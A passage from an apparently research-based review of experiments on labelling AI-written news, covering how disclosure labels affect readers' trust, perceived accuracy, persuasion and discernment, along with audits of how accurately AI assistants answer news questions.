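Participants rated the organisation's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, averaging 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Ratings of the article itself hardly differed. On a four-point scale, accuracy averaged 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it, and fairness ratings were just as close.

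Wang and colleagues showed British readers an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page designed to look like BBC News. The ChatGPT line at the end did lower readers' confidence in the article's accuracy, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and their interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. The participants came from a panel built on randomly drawn addresses, so they represent the public better than the paid volunteers in most of this research.

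The two experiments used different scales, so comparing them means converting their results to Cohen's d. Toff and Simon report standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.4, which makes their loss of trust about 0.17 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues report standard errors instead. For accuracy, the standard error is 0.029 before survey weighting, with 1,898 people who saw the label and 1,963 who did not, so

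$$SD \approx \frac{SE}{\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}} = \frac{0.029}{\sqrt{1/1898 + 1/1963}} \approx 0.9$$

The same steps give an effect size for every outcome.

| Experiment | What readers rated | Effect of the label (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | trust in the outlet | −0.17 |
| | accuracy of the article | −0.05 |
| | fairness of the article | −0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | accuracy of the article | −0.18 |
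| | interest in the policy | −0.10 |
| | support for the policy | −0.02 |
| | concern about online misinformation | −0.01 |

By the usual convention, all of these effects are very small. The two results for accuracy may also be closer than they look. With about 740 people on each side, the American loss could be as large as 0.15 standard deviations, and the British one could be as small as 0.10. The questions also differed, since the Americans rated the article's accuracy while the British rated their confidence in its accuracy. A reader who finds nothing wrong with an article can still lose confidence in it after learning that a chatbot wrote it.

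Wang and colleagues also had half of the participants read a version of the article that argued only for universal basic income, while the rest read one that also gave the critics' case. The one-sided version scored 0.10 points lower on accuracy, so the British penalty for the ChatGPT line was at least as large as the penalty for leaving out the other side.

### Whose trust falls

Toff and Simon found that the label lowered trust in the outlet most among people who trusted news most. People with no trust in news rated the outlet about the same with or without the label. They had expected people who distrust journalists to respond well to machine-written news, in line with the machine heuristic. The label lowered trust only among people who did well on four questions about how journalists work.

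Readers who know that reporters phone people and check documents may have a clearer idea of what an AI article lacks. But part of the pattern could come from the rating scale, since someone who would give any news outlet 1 out of 10 can hardly go lower. The sample also leaned towards educated people who trust news, so Toff and Simon had limited evidence about those who don't.

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* covers a larger set of tests. The organisation, which advises newsrooms, worked with Toff on two experiments and a survey. For the survey, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put disclosures on real stories, with a link to a questionnaire. Of the readers who answered, 42 percent said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 percent said it made them more likely to.

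In this survey, people who distrusted news were *more* likely to report that the label had reduced their trust, which seems to contradict the American experiment. The methods explain the difference, because survey respondents described how their own trust had changed, while an experiment compares ratings from separate groups. A reader with almost no faith in the press may say that AI lowers their trust and still give the same rating they would have given without the label. In the first of the two experiments, with 3,995 people, those who distrusted news had equally low confidence in the organisation whichever disclosure they saw, which fits this explanation.

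The 42 percent is also a poor guide to ordinary readers, because people with strong feelings about AI had the most reason to click the survey link. In the same survey, 30 percent said newsrooms should never use AI. Trusting News' *Explain how you use (or don't use) AI* puts that share at around 20 percent in later surveys, but some of the drop may be because those surveys asked different kinds of people.

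### How much of the work AI did

Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026), in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, compared three labels for AI's share of the work, "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". They showed Americans a 120-word item about a fashion trend, attributed either to the news agency Reuters or to a marketing company's blog. The label appeared beside the headline, and a footnote explained AI's role. The analysis covered 415 people.

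Message credibility, the average of how believable, accurate and authentic readers rated the text, was 5.03 out of 7 for "influenced", 4.41 for "assisted" and 3.85 for "generated". The highest and lowest scores differ by about 0.76 standard deviations, roughly four times the effects in the table above.

The study's design probably explains much of the size of that effect. The researchers excluded 85 of their 500 recruits, most of them because they could not say which label they had seen, so everyone in the analysis had read and remembered the label. In the German experiment with ChatGPT's diet advice, only 35 percent of the people shown a label could name the author. The footnote also listed all three terms, so readers could see that "generated" meant the most AI involvement. Someone who sees the word alone on a news site can't make that comparison.

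The label made no reliable difference to source credibility, which depended on the publisher, with Reuters scoring 5.21 and the blog 4.61. In the American study, the label lowered trust in the outlet but not in the article. The two findings may not conflict, because every reader of the fashion item learned that AI had played some part. Merle and colleagues compared three AI labels and had no group without one, so they could not measure the loss from disclosure itself. If any use of AI lowers trust in a publisher by about the same amount, their comparison would not show it.

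Readers who thought AI was good at writing, editing and checking news rated the source higher, but those who felt competent at using AI did not. The researchers were surprised that this kind of AI literacy mattered so little, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*.

The credibility advantage of "AI-influenced" does not make it the best label, because all three groups read the same item and at most one of the words could describe it accurately. A newsroom that put "influenced" on an article drafted by a model would gain credibility by misleading readers, and Merle and colleagues say that the word must match what the newsroom did. According to their footnote, even "generated" text had some human editing. The news item was about fashion, and readers might judge the same words differently on a report about a war.

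Learning that AI did more of the work doesn't always put readers off. In a study by Gilardi and colleagues, Swiss readers were about as willing to continue reading an AI-generated article as an AI-assisted one, though this measured their interest in the article, not whether they believed it.

Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, designed and tested visual disclosures of how people and AI shared the work on an article. They warn that these visuals can change readers' view of what AI did. A graphic that gives the human part too much space would mislead readers just as flattering wording would.

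### Which task AI did

The two Trusting News experiments covered five tasks. In both, one group saw a disclosure and another read the same story without one.

| Task disclosed | Publisher named | Change in trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| transcribing interviews | invented | small, reliable fall |
| analysing documents | invented | small, reliable fall |
| writing a first draft for a journalist to edit | invented | fall that chance could explain |
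| summarising the story | real | fall that chance could explain |
| translating the story | real | almost none |

The experiment doesn't show that readers lost more trust the more of the journalism AI did, with drafting the story reducing trust the most and transcription the least. It doesn't show the opposite either, because a reliable fall in trust for one task and an unreliable fall for another can be about the same size.

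The results for summaries and translations are hard to attribute to the tasks alone. That experiment, with 2,008 people, used stories from USA Today and Swiss Info, named the publisher and linked to its AI policy. Any of these may have reassured readers. Trusting News acknowledges that differences between its studies make precise conclusions difficult.

A conjoint experiment is better suited to comparing tasks, because participants judge items that vary in several features at random and researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) ran one with 683 people and found that every disclosure of a task lowered perceived trustworthiness, by an amount that depended on the task and the reader. Naming a modest task may therefore reduce the loss, but the evidence does not suggest that readers will accept any use of AI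 once they know how limited it was.

### Who checked it, and how

The experiment with the invented publisher also varied how much the label explained. One version said only that AI was used. Another added how the newsroom had used it, a third added that a person had reviewed the result, and the fullest also gave the newsroom's reason for using AI. Readers' confidence in the organisation and their comfort with the label rose as the label explained more. The gain came mostly from people who trusted news, the group a bare label put off most.

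Confidence was highest among readers who saw no label or a label saying that the newsroom had used no AI. Publishers therefore seem to gain little by advertising human work, perhaps because readers already assume that a person wrote an unlabelled story. When a label did mention AI, adding an explanation restored only part of the lost confidence.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that explaining the use of AI in a disclosure lowered trust. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and excluded six who had missed or not read a disclosure. The remaining 34 read twelve short articles in three sets of four, with each set attributed to a different fictional news outlet. ChatGPT had produced all the articles from real reports, lightly editing some and largely rewriting others.

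The first set of articles had no disclosures. In the next two sets, 16 people saw one-line notices, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other 18 saw a paragraph that described what AI had been used for, stated that a person had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see which news report it came from. After each set, they rated the outlet and decided whether they would subscribe.

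| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the articles (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The disclosure paragraph lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2, but not in political ones. Subscriptions fell most when the disclosure described heavy use of AI. One participant saw no reason to subscribe to an outlet that "makes most of the stuff with AI" when anyone could get the news that way.

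These percentages come from very few people. The 28 percent is ten acceptances in 36 decisions by 18 people, and its difference from 50 percent narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. For heavy AI use alone, four of the 18 would subscribe. That difference just passed the threshold, but probably wouldn't have with one more subscriber. The set without disclosures also always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the tokens could be mistaken for an effect of disclosure. Comparing the one-line group with the detailed group avoids this problem because both followed the same order, but the groups had only 16 and 18 people.

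The rise in source-checking is harder to interpret than the fall in subscriptions. Prajod and colleagues treated a spent token as a sign of distrust, but in interviews 22 participants said they had spent tokens out of interest in the topic, and 19 mentioned trust. A notice that prompts readers to check an article's sources may be doing what publishers want, even if trust scores don't rise.

The campus result and the larger American one need not conflict, because the longer notices added different information. For lightly edited articles, the one-line campus notice mentioned an extra layer of editing just before publication. The paragraph-long notice listed help with structure, language and "fact-check suggestions", so its readers learned of both more AI use and more supervision. The American labels kept the task the same and added only facts about it. Length may matter too, since campus readers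 saw the paragraph eight times in under an hour, and six participants said that people would probably skip such notices. The American experiment, with 3,995 people, deserves more weight on whether explanation reassures readers, although it did not ask anyone to subscribe.

Many of the campus participants wanted a short notice that readers could open for details. The second American experiment tested a similar design, a disclosure that appeared only when readers moved the pointer over an icon. Only 44 percent noticed it, compared with more than 80 percent for a notice in the sidebar or below the story. Trusting News suggests that a notice readers must click on may be a "happy medium". But if such a notice preserves trust only because most people never see it, the publisher is keeping that trust by leaving most readers uninformed. A short notice in plain view that readers could open for details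 would avoid this problem.

### Which sources it drew on

Toff and Simon also gave some participants an article that ended with a list of links to the reports the software had used. The AI label reduced trust in the outlet mainly among readers who did not see this list.

The list made little difference by itself. Averaged over articles with and without the AI label, trust in the outlet was 5.8 with the list and 5.6 without it, and accuracy was 2.07 with the list and 2.01 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

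One explanation is that the list shows readers where the facts came from. They may wonder about this when they learn that software wrote an article, but not when they assume that a reporter gathered the facts. Readers might also trust the article more because they trust the news organisations listed. Toff and Simon propose testing lists that mix outlets from different political sides, which would help to separate these explanations. If the outlets' reputations explain the effect, a list could reassure readers even when the article misreports its sources, because few readers will open every link.

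Still, readers can use a list of sources to compare an article with the report it came from, but they must take the publisher's word that an editor approved the text.

### Whether a label changes what readers believe

A reader can trust an article less and still be persuaded by it. In the British experiment, the ChatGPT line lowered confidence in the article but lowered support for universal basic income by only 0.022 points on a five-point scale. The data make a drop of more than about 0.11 points unlikely.

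The question about support was sensitive enough to show a change, since people who read the one-sided article supported the policy 0.31 points more than those who read the balanced one. The article's content affected their views far more than its supposed author did. Wang and colleagues suggest that one reading is unlikely to shift opinions on such a policy because they reflect settled political commitments, but that can't be the whole explanation, since reading the one-sided article once did make a difference.

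Readers might also have kept their views because they missed the line at the end. An American experiment with more than 1,500 people makes this explanation less likely. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, studied messages about public policy. More than nine in ten of those shown a label believed it, yet the messages persuaded people as much with an AI label as without one.

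Disclosure may affect perceived accuracy and persuasion differently because readers use different evidence for each. Most people can't check a figure in an article, so the author's identity is one of the few clues they have to its accuracy. They can judge an argument by reading it, and if they find it convincing, they may see no reason to reject it because software wrote it. If so, a label will do little to protect readers from a persuasive text, though it can help publishers avoid the charge of hiding their use of AI.

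### Invented outlets and single articles

Most of these tests differ from ordinary news reading in the publisher they named or in how little people read.

| Test | Publisher that readers saw | Amount of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | invented | one article |
| Wang and colleagues | page resembling BBC News | one article |
| Merle and colleagues | Reuters or a company blog | one short item |
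| Trusting News, first experiment | invented | one story |
| Trusting News, second experiment | USA Today or Swiss Info | one story |
| Prajod and colleagues | invented | twelve articles in an hour |

An invented outlet has no reputation, so a label probably affects readers' trust in it more than it would at a newspaper they have read for years. But a well-known newspaper has more trust to lose, and the people who trusted news most reacted most strongly to the label. The second Trusting News experiment found no reliable loss of trust in two real publishers, but it also tested different tasks, so it does not show whether using real publishers explains the result.

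Testing readers on a single article measures their first reaction to a label, but many readers have already seen AI labels. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 24 percent of people across nine countries had seen one in the past week. Regular readers of a site that labels many stories might stop noticing the labels, or get used to them, as the British participants seemed to after a short introduction to generative AI. Or they might lose a little trust with each label until they cancel their subscriptions. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same readers of a real publication for months.

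## Calibrated trust and the text that carries no label

When a label lowers readers' trust in a story, their judgment improves if the story is invented and worsens if it is accurate. Most experiments on bylines and labels can't distinguish these two effects because the researchers did not vary whether the articles were accurate.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the text really is. If 90 of every 100 articles on a site are accurate, a calibrated reader gives an article picked at random about a 90 percent chance of being accurate. Discernment is the gap between readers' average rating of true items and their average rating of false ones:

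$$\text{discernment} = \text{mean rating of true items} - \text{mean rating of false items}$$

Suppose readers rate true items 4.0 and false items 3.0 on some scale. The invented figures below show how different notices might change those ratings.

| Notice | True items | False items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| label that takes 0.2 off every item | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
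| reassuring note that adds 0.3 to every item | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| warning that takes 0.2 off false items only | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A publisher that only surveyed its readers' trust would see that the label lowered it and the reassuring note raised it, and would favor the note, even though neither helps readers tell a true article from a false one.

Readers can also have calibrated trust without discernment, or the reverse. On the site with 90 accurate articles in 100, someone who gives every article a 90 percent chance of being accurate has the right amount of trust overall but no discernment. Someone who gives the accurate articles 60 percent and the inaccurate ones 20 percent tells them apart well, but trusts the site far too little, at 56 percent on average. Calibration is harder to measure than discernment, because a rating of 4 out of 6 isn't a probability and researchers would also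 have to know how often text of that kind is accurate. Experiments that vary the truth of the text therefore mostly measure discernment. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, readers of unlabelled academic summaries showed no reliable discernment.

### How accurate AI answers about the news are

Whether a label lowers trust by too much or too little depends on how accurate the labelled text is. The most detailed evidence about news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of four AI assistants, in 14 languages. They told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing,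 context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the overall figure to 45 percent from an average of about 34 percent for the other three. Sourcing issues include missing links and links to pages that don't support the claim, which matter less to someone reading a newspaper article. The most relevant figure for that reader is the 20 percent of answers with a significant accuracy issue, such as a wrong fact or an altered quotation. An answer usually makes several statements, so the share of wrong statements was probably lower.

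The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on subjects that mix fact with opinion. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found a significant issue in 48 percent of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9 percent of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from one of the station's satirical programmes as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

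In the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. The journalists graded only the assistants, so none of these figures can be compared with an error rate for human reporting. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to take more care with news content.

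In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures when it called for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of their news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other organisations have tested newer assistants with different questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods that the more sensitive questions touched on. But the chatbots presented outdated figures as current and gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

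Two tests from August 2026 gave different results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But when Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims then circulating online, some repeated the falsehoods, even after the charity had published corrections. Neither test gives a percentage that can be compared with the EBU's 20 percent.

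In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. If one answer in five has a serious factual error, complete trust is not justified.

AI-written text that a newsroom edits may be more accurate than an assistant's answer. An assistant finds its own sources, and nobody reads the answer before the user does. A newsroom can give the model a reporter's finished article to shorten, which leaves it fewer facts to get wrong, and an editor can compare the result with the original. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, write that the large news organisations seem to use AI in this supervised way.

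Editors don't catch every AI error. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes by publishers, including the Mississippi Free Press and the New York Times. The list can't show how often editors miss errors, because nobody counts the AI-assisted articles that were right. To react sensibly to a newsroom's label, readers would most need to know the error rate for edited AI text, which no study described here has measured.

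### One label on true and false headlines

In 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed 1,975 Americans 16 headlines to test how an AI label affects people's responses to true and false news. The headlines looked like Facebook posts, with a picture and no publisher's name. Eight of the stories were true and came from mainstream news sites, and eight were false and came from fact-checkers' files. Each story had two versions, the original headline and one ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, from 1 to 6, and the other half how likely they would be to share them.

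The label read "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". One group of participants saw it on all eight of ChatGPT's headlines, and another saw it on only four. A third saw it on four of ChatGPT's headlines and, wrongly, on four written by people. A fourth group saw no AI labels but saw every false headline marked as false, and a fifth saw no labels at all.

| Label | Headlines that carried it | Change in ratings (accuracy and sharing combined) |
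|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | ChatGPT's, when all had the label | −0.17 |
| AI-generated | human-written, by mistake | −0.12 to −0.20, depending on the comparison |
| False | false headlines | −0.56 |

The AI label lowered participants' accuracy ratings whether or not a machine had written the headline, and by a similar amount for true and false headlines. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and the AI label left this gap, a measure of discernment, roughly unchanged. The "false" label lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no reliable effect on true ones, which implies that discernment rose to about 1.9 points.

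The penalty also applied to headlines that readers would otherwise have preferred. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, though both covered the same stories. The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's versions by 0.21 points, cancelling nearly all of that advantage.

There is a reason in the design why the label couldn't improve discernment here. If a label takes *p* points off every item that carries it, then the change in discernment is

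$$\Delta D = p \times (q_F - q_T)$$

where *q_F* is the share of false items with the label and *q_T* the share of true items with it. Half of the false headlines and half of the true ones came from ChatGPT, so the two shares were equal and the change was zero. This was a sensible way to find out whether people react to the label or to the story. It doesn't settle whether an AI label helps readers in a place where machine-written text is wrong more often than human text, because there the label would fall mostly on false items.

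In a second experiment, with 3,001 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi tested why the label lowers ratings. An unexplained label lowered headline ratings by about 0.1 points, and the drop was about the same when participants read that AI had picked the topic and written the whole article. The label had no reliable effect when participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. People seem to take an unexplained label to mean that no journalist was involved. If large newsrooms do supervise their AI, readers who rate their articles lower because of an unexplained label are relying on a false assumption.

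The label did not reduce participants' trust in news or journalists in general, in either experiment. Altay and Gilardi had expected that it would.

### A label that raised belief in false posts

Labels can also shift the perceived credibility of true and false items in opposite directions. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 had written all eight posts, four accurate and four misleading, about food safety and disease prevention. Each post appeared randomly with or without a red line of text above it that read, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

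Lin and Zhang report their results as differences from accurate posts with the label. Adding up their estimates gives the following pattern.

| | Accurate posts | Misleading posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| Label | 0 (baseline) | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of misleading posts by 0.71. Without the label, participants found the accurate posts clearly more credible than the misleading ones. With it, they found the two about equally credible, and the small lead for the misleading posts could be chance.

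Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite, that a label would make readers more careful and so help true posts and hurt false ones. They later suggested that readers take the label as a sign of objectivity, as the machine heuristic would predict, which makes a false claim stated as fact sound more reliable. An accurate explanation loses the credibility that a human expert would have given it. The experiment measured neither of these beliefs. It is also hard to see why readers who can't tell true posts from false ones would apply a different rule of thumb to each.

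The wording may have contributed, since "detected" suggests that somebody has examined the post. Readers may have taken the red line as a sign that the platform had looked at the post and let it stand. Altay and Gilardi's label did not suggest this. A more mundane explanation is that the label made people less sure of their first impression, which would pull high ratings down and low ones up. In a pretest, Lin and Zhang had kept only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and misleading ones that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5, so the misleading posts had much more room to rise.

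The result also depends heavily on one of the two topics, food. For a participant with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of the misleading food posts by 1.05 points. If the average over both topics was 0.71, the gain for the disease posts was probably nearer 0.4. Each topic had only two misleading posts, so a peculiarity of one food post could account for much of the effect. Lin and Zhang checked whether individual posts affected the result and found no sign that they did, but acknowledge that eight posts are too few for a strong test. The label raised the credibility of the misleading food posts less among people with more negative attitudes to AI, though even they rated those posts 0.69 points higher with it. They also marked down accurate posts more.

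A larger Chinese experiment from the same months did not find this pattern. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, recruited 800 people through Credamo, the survey platform Lin and Zhang used, and showed them accurate and inaccurate posts. AI labels did not reliably change perceived accuracy or credibility, and their effect did not reliably depend on whether the post was accurate. Their effect on willingness to share did depend on accuracy, slightly favouring the inaccurate posts. So the difference between Chinese and Western readers that Lin and Zhang propose can't fully explain their result.

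One difference between the two designs may matter. Li and Yang gave one group labels on everything and the other group none, while everyone in Lin and Zhang's experiment could see labelled and unlabelled posts side by side.

### What the missing label implies

People judge a labelled text partly by comparing it with the texts around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. Humans had written all the profiles, but the researchers labelled some as AI-written. The label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

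There is a similar result for news. According to Altay and Gilardi, an American experiment by Longoni and colleagues found that an AI label on a human-written headline lowered its perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw some headlines labelled as AI and others as human. Most disclosure experiments that use a single article can't capture this difference, because the reader has nothing to compare the article with.

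Labelling only some items can also change how people see the unlabelled ones. This idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then believed the unmarked false headlines a little more, as though someone had checked those too. They called this the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, belief in unmarked headlines rose about a third as much as belief in marked ones fell. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, note that adding a "verified" label to true headlines eliminated the effect.

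The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which readers give unlabelled items more credit because others carry labels. It takes one more step of reasoning than the fact-checking version, because the reader has to infer first that a person made the unlabelled item, and then that human-made items are more likely to be true.

The clearest evidence for the effect comes from images. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI pictures of mostly political events. Some groups saw labels on three of the AI pictures. Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened. The labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057.

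This side effect may have done little harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, while belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, an increase that could be due to chance. If most of the added belief went to real photographs, it was justified, but the experiment was too small to settle whether the two increases differ.

Other image experiments agree only in part. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labelling some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and that labels lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think that humans were less involved in making a political image, but did not change how true they thought it was or whether they would engage with it.

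LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, summarise an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which participants used the labels on AI images to judge the claims beside them. The labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with labelled AI images, as intended. But they also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with those images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

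The evidence for text is thinner. Altay and Gilardi tested whether unlabelled headlines gained credibility and found no reliable evidence of this in either experiment. Their first experiment may have been too small to detect a gain. The label's direct effect was 0.17 points, plus or minus about 0.13. If the gain for unlabelled headlines were a fifth to a third of that effect, as in the studies of images and fact-checks, it would be only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

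Their second experiment had another problem. Before it started, everyone, including the group that saw no labels, read that any AI-generated headline would carry a label. Both groups therefore already had reason to think that a person had written every unlabelled headline, so the labels could hardly strengthen that belief.

The same reasoning may explain why the effect shows up more clearly for pictures. Readers mostly seem to assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text, so they learn little about it from labels on other texts. But many people are now suspicious of pictures, even real photographs, as Adena and colleagues found, so a missing label can reassure them. If readers become as suspicious of text, the effect could grow there too.

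### When half the AI articles carry a label

An invented example shows how much a missing label ought to count for. A site publishes 100 articles. People wrote 60 of them, and 95 percent of those are accurate. AI wrote the other 40, and the site labels only half, so 80 articles carry no label. If the AI articles are 90 percent accurate, the accuracy of the unlabelled pool is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.90}{80} = \frac{57 + 18}{80} = 93.75\%$$

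If the AI articles are only 50 percent accurate, the same calculation gives 67 accurate articles out of 80, or 83.75 percent. Readers who assume that people wrote every unlabelled article expect 95 percent to be accurate.

| Accuracy of the AI articles | All 100 articles | The 80 without a label | What readers expect if they take those for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 93.75% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% | 91.25% | 95% |
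| 50% | 77% | 83.75% | 95% |

The excess trust is the share of AI articles in the unlabelled pool multiplied by the difference in accuracy between human and AI articles. Here a quarter of the pool is AI-written, so a 5-point difference gives an excess of 1.25 points and a 45-point difference gives 11.25. If a site labelled 36 of its 40 AI articles, only four would be left in the unlabelled pool, and the excess would fall to about 2.8 points even if AI articles were 50 percent accurate.

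Readers are right to trust unlabelled articles somewhat more once the site starts labelling, though it is a mistake to assume they are all human-written. Before labelling, an article picked at random had a 60 percent chance of being human-written. Afterwards, an unlabelled one has a 75 percent chance, and in the last row of the table its chance of being accurate is 83.75 percent instead of 77.

Whether partial labelling improves trust in the unlabelled articles therefore depends on what readers assumed beforehand. On the site whose AI articles are 50 percent accurate, a reader who always assumed that people wrote everything expected 95 percent accuracy when the true figure was 77, an overestimate of 18 points. Labelling half of the AI articles cuts that overestimate to 11.25 points for the articles left unlabelled. A more suspicious reader, who knew about the mixture, correctly expected 77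 percent. If that reader now takes a missing label as proof of a human author, they will overestimate the accuracy of the unlabelled articles by 11.25 points.

In the example, readers should also trust the labelled articles roughly 5 percentage points less than human ones if AI text is 90 percent accurate, and 45 points less if it is 50 percent accurate. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 6, about 4 percent of the scale's length. A rating isn't a probability, so the comparison is loose. But a penalty that size is about right for AI text that is nearly as accurate as a journalist's, and far too small for text that is wrong half the time.

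An indiscriminate label can still help readers a little in telling true from false. Suppose the site labelled all 40 AI articles and the label took 0.2 points off each. If 90 percent of the AI articles were accurate, the label would appear on 4 of the site's 7 inaccurate articles and 36 of its 93 accurate ones. By the formula above, discernment would rise by 0.2 × (0.57 − 0.39), or about 0.04 points. If only 50 percent were accurate, the label would appear on 20 of the 23 inaccurate articles and 20 of the 77 accurate ones, and discernment would rise by about 0.12 points. Altay and Gilardi's "false" label added nearly five times as much, but someone has to find out which articles are false before using it.

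These calculations assume that the labelled and unlabelled AI articles are equally good, which may not be true. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit of social media, where uploaders and platforms do the labelling, in which only 61 percent of test uploads with standard markers of AI origin received a label. A publisher that discloses its use of AI may also check the articles, while one that hides it may not. Suppose that the 20 labelled articles are 90 percent accurate and the 20 unlabelled AI articles 50 percent. The unlabelled pool is then 83.75 percent accurate, so a reader who marks down labelled articles will trust the less accurate group more.

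## Arguments for and against disclosing AI authorship

A publisher that labels its AI articles can lose trust without helping readers tell true stories from false ones. Supporters of disclosure offer four arguments for labeling them anyway. Some of the premises in these arguments are empirical, so experiments and surveys can count against them, while others are moral.

| Argument for disclosure | Premises that evidence can test | Premises that evidence cannot settle |
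|---|---|---|
| It earns trust | readers reward openness about AI | none |
| It gives readers information they need | authorship is a clue to accuracy, and readers use the clue well | readers should be able to judge for themselves |
| It avoids misleading readers | readers assume a human author and care whether they are right | leaving them with that false belief is wrong |
| It keeps someone answerable for errors | disclosure makes errors easier to report, trace and correct | someone ought to answer for what a publisher prints |

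### What readers ask for

At the end of their experiment on the AI label, Toff and Simon asked participants whether news organisations should alert readers when they use AI. Among those who had seen no label, 81.3 percent said yes and 15.0 percent said they didn't need to know, provided that the outlet stood by its reporting. Among those who had seen a label, the figures were 84 and 11.3 percent.

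Among people who wanted a notice, 78 percent (roughly 64 percent of all participants) wanted a note explaining how the newsroom had used AI, and half (roughly 41 percent of all participants) wanted bylines that credited AI. Some suggested a universal symbol, or a panel like the nutrition table on food packaging. The participants were more educated and more liberal than the American public, and they gave up nothing by asking for a notice.

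Larger surveys show which uses of AI bother people. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States about news made in four ways.

| How the news is made | Comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| entirely by AI | 12% |
| mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
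| entirely by a journalist | 62% |

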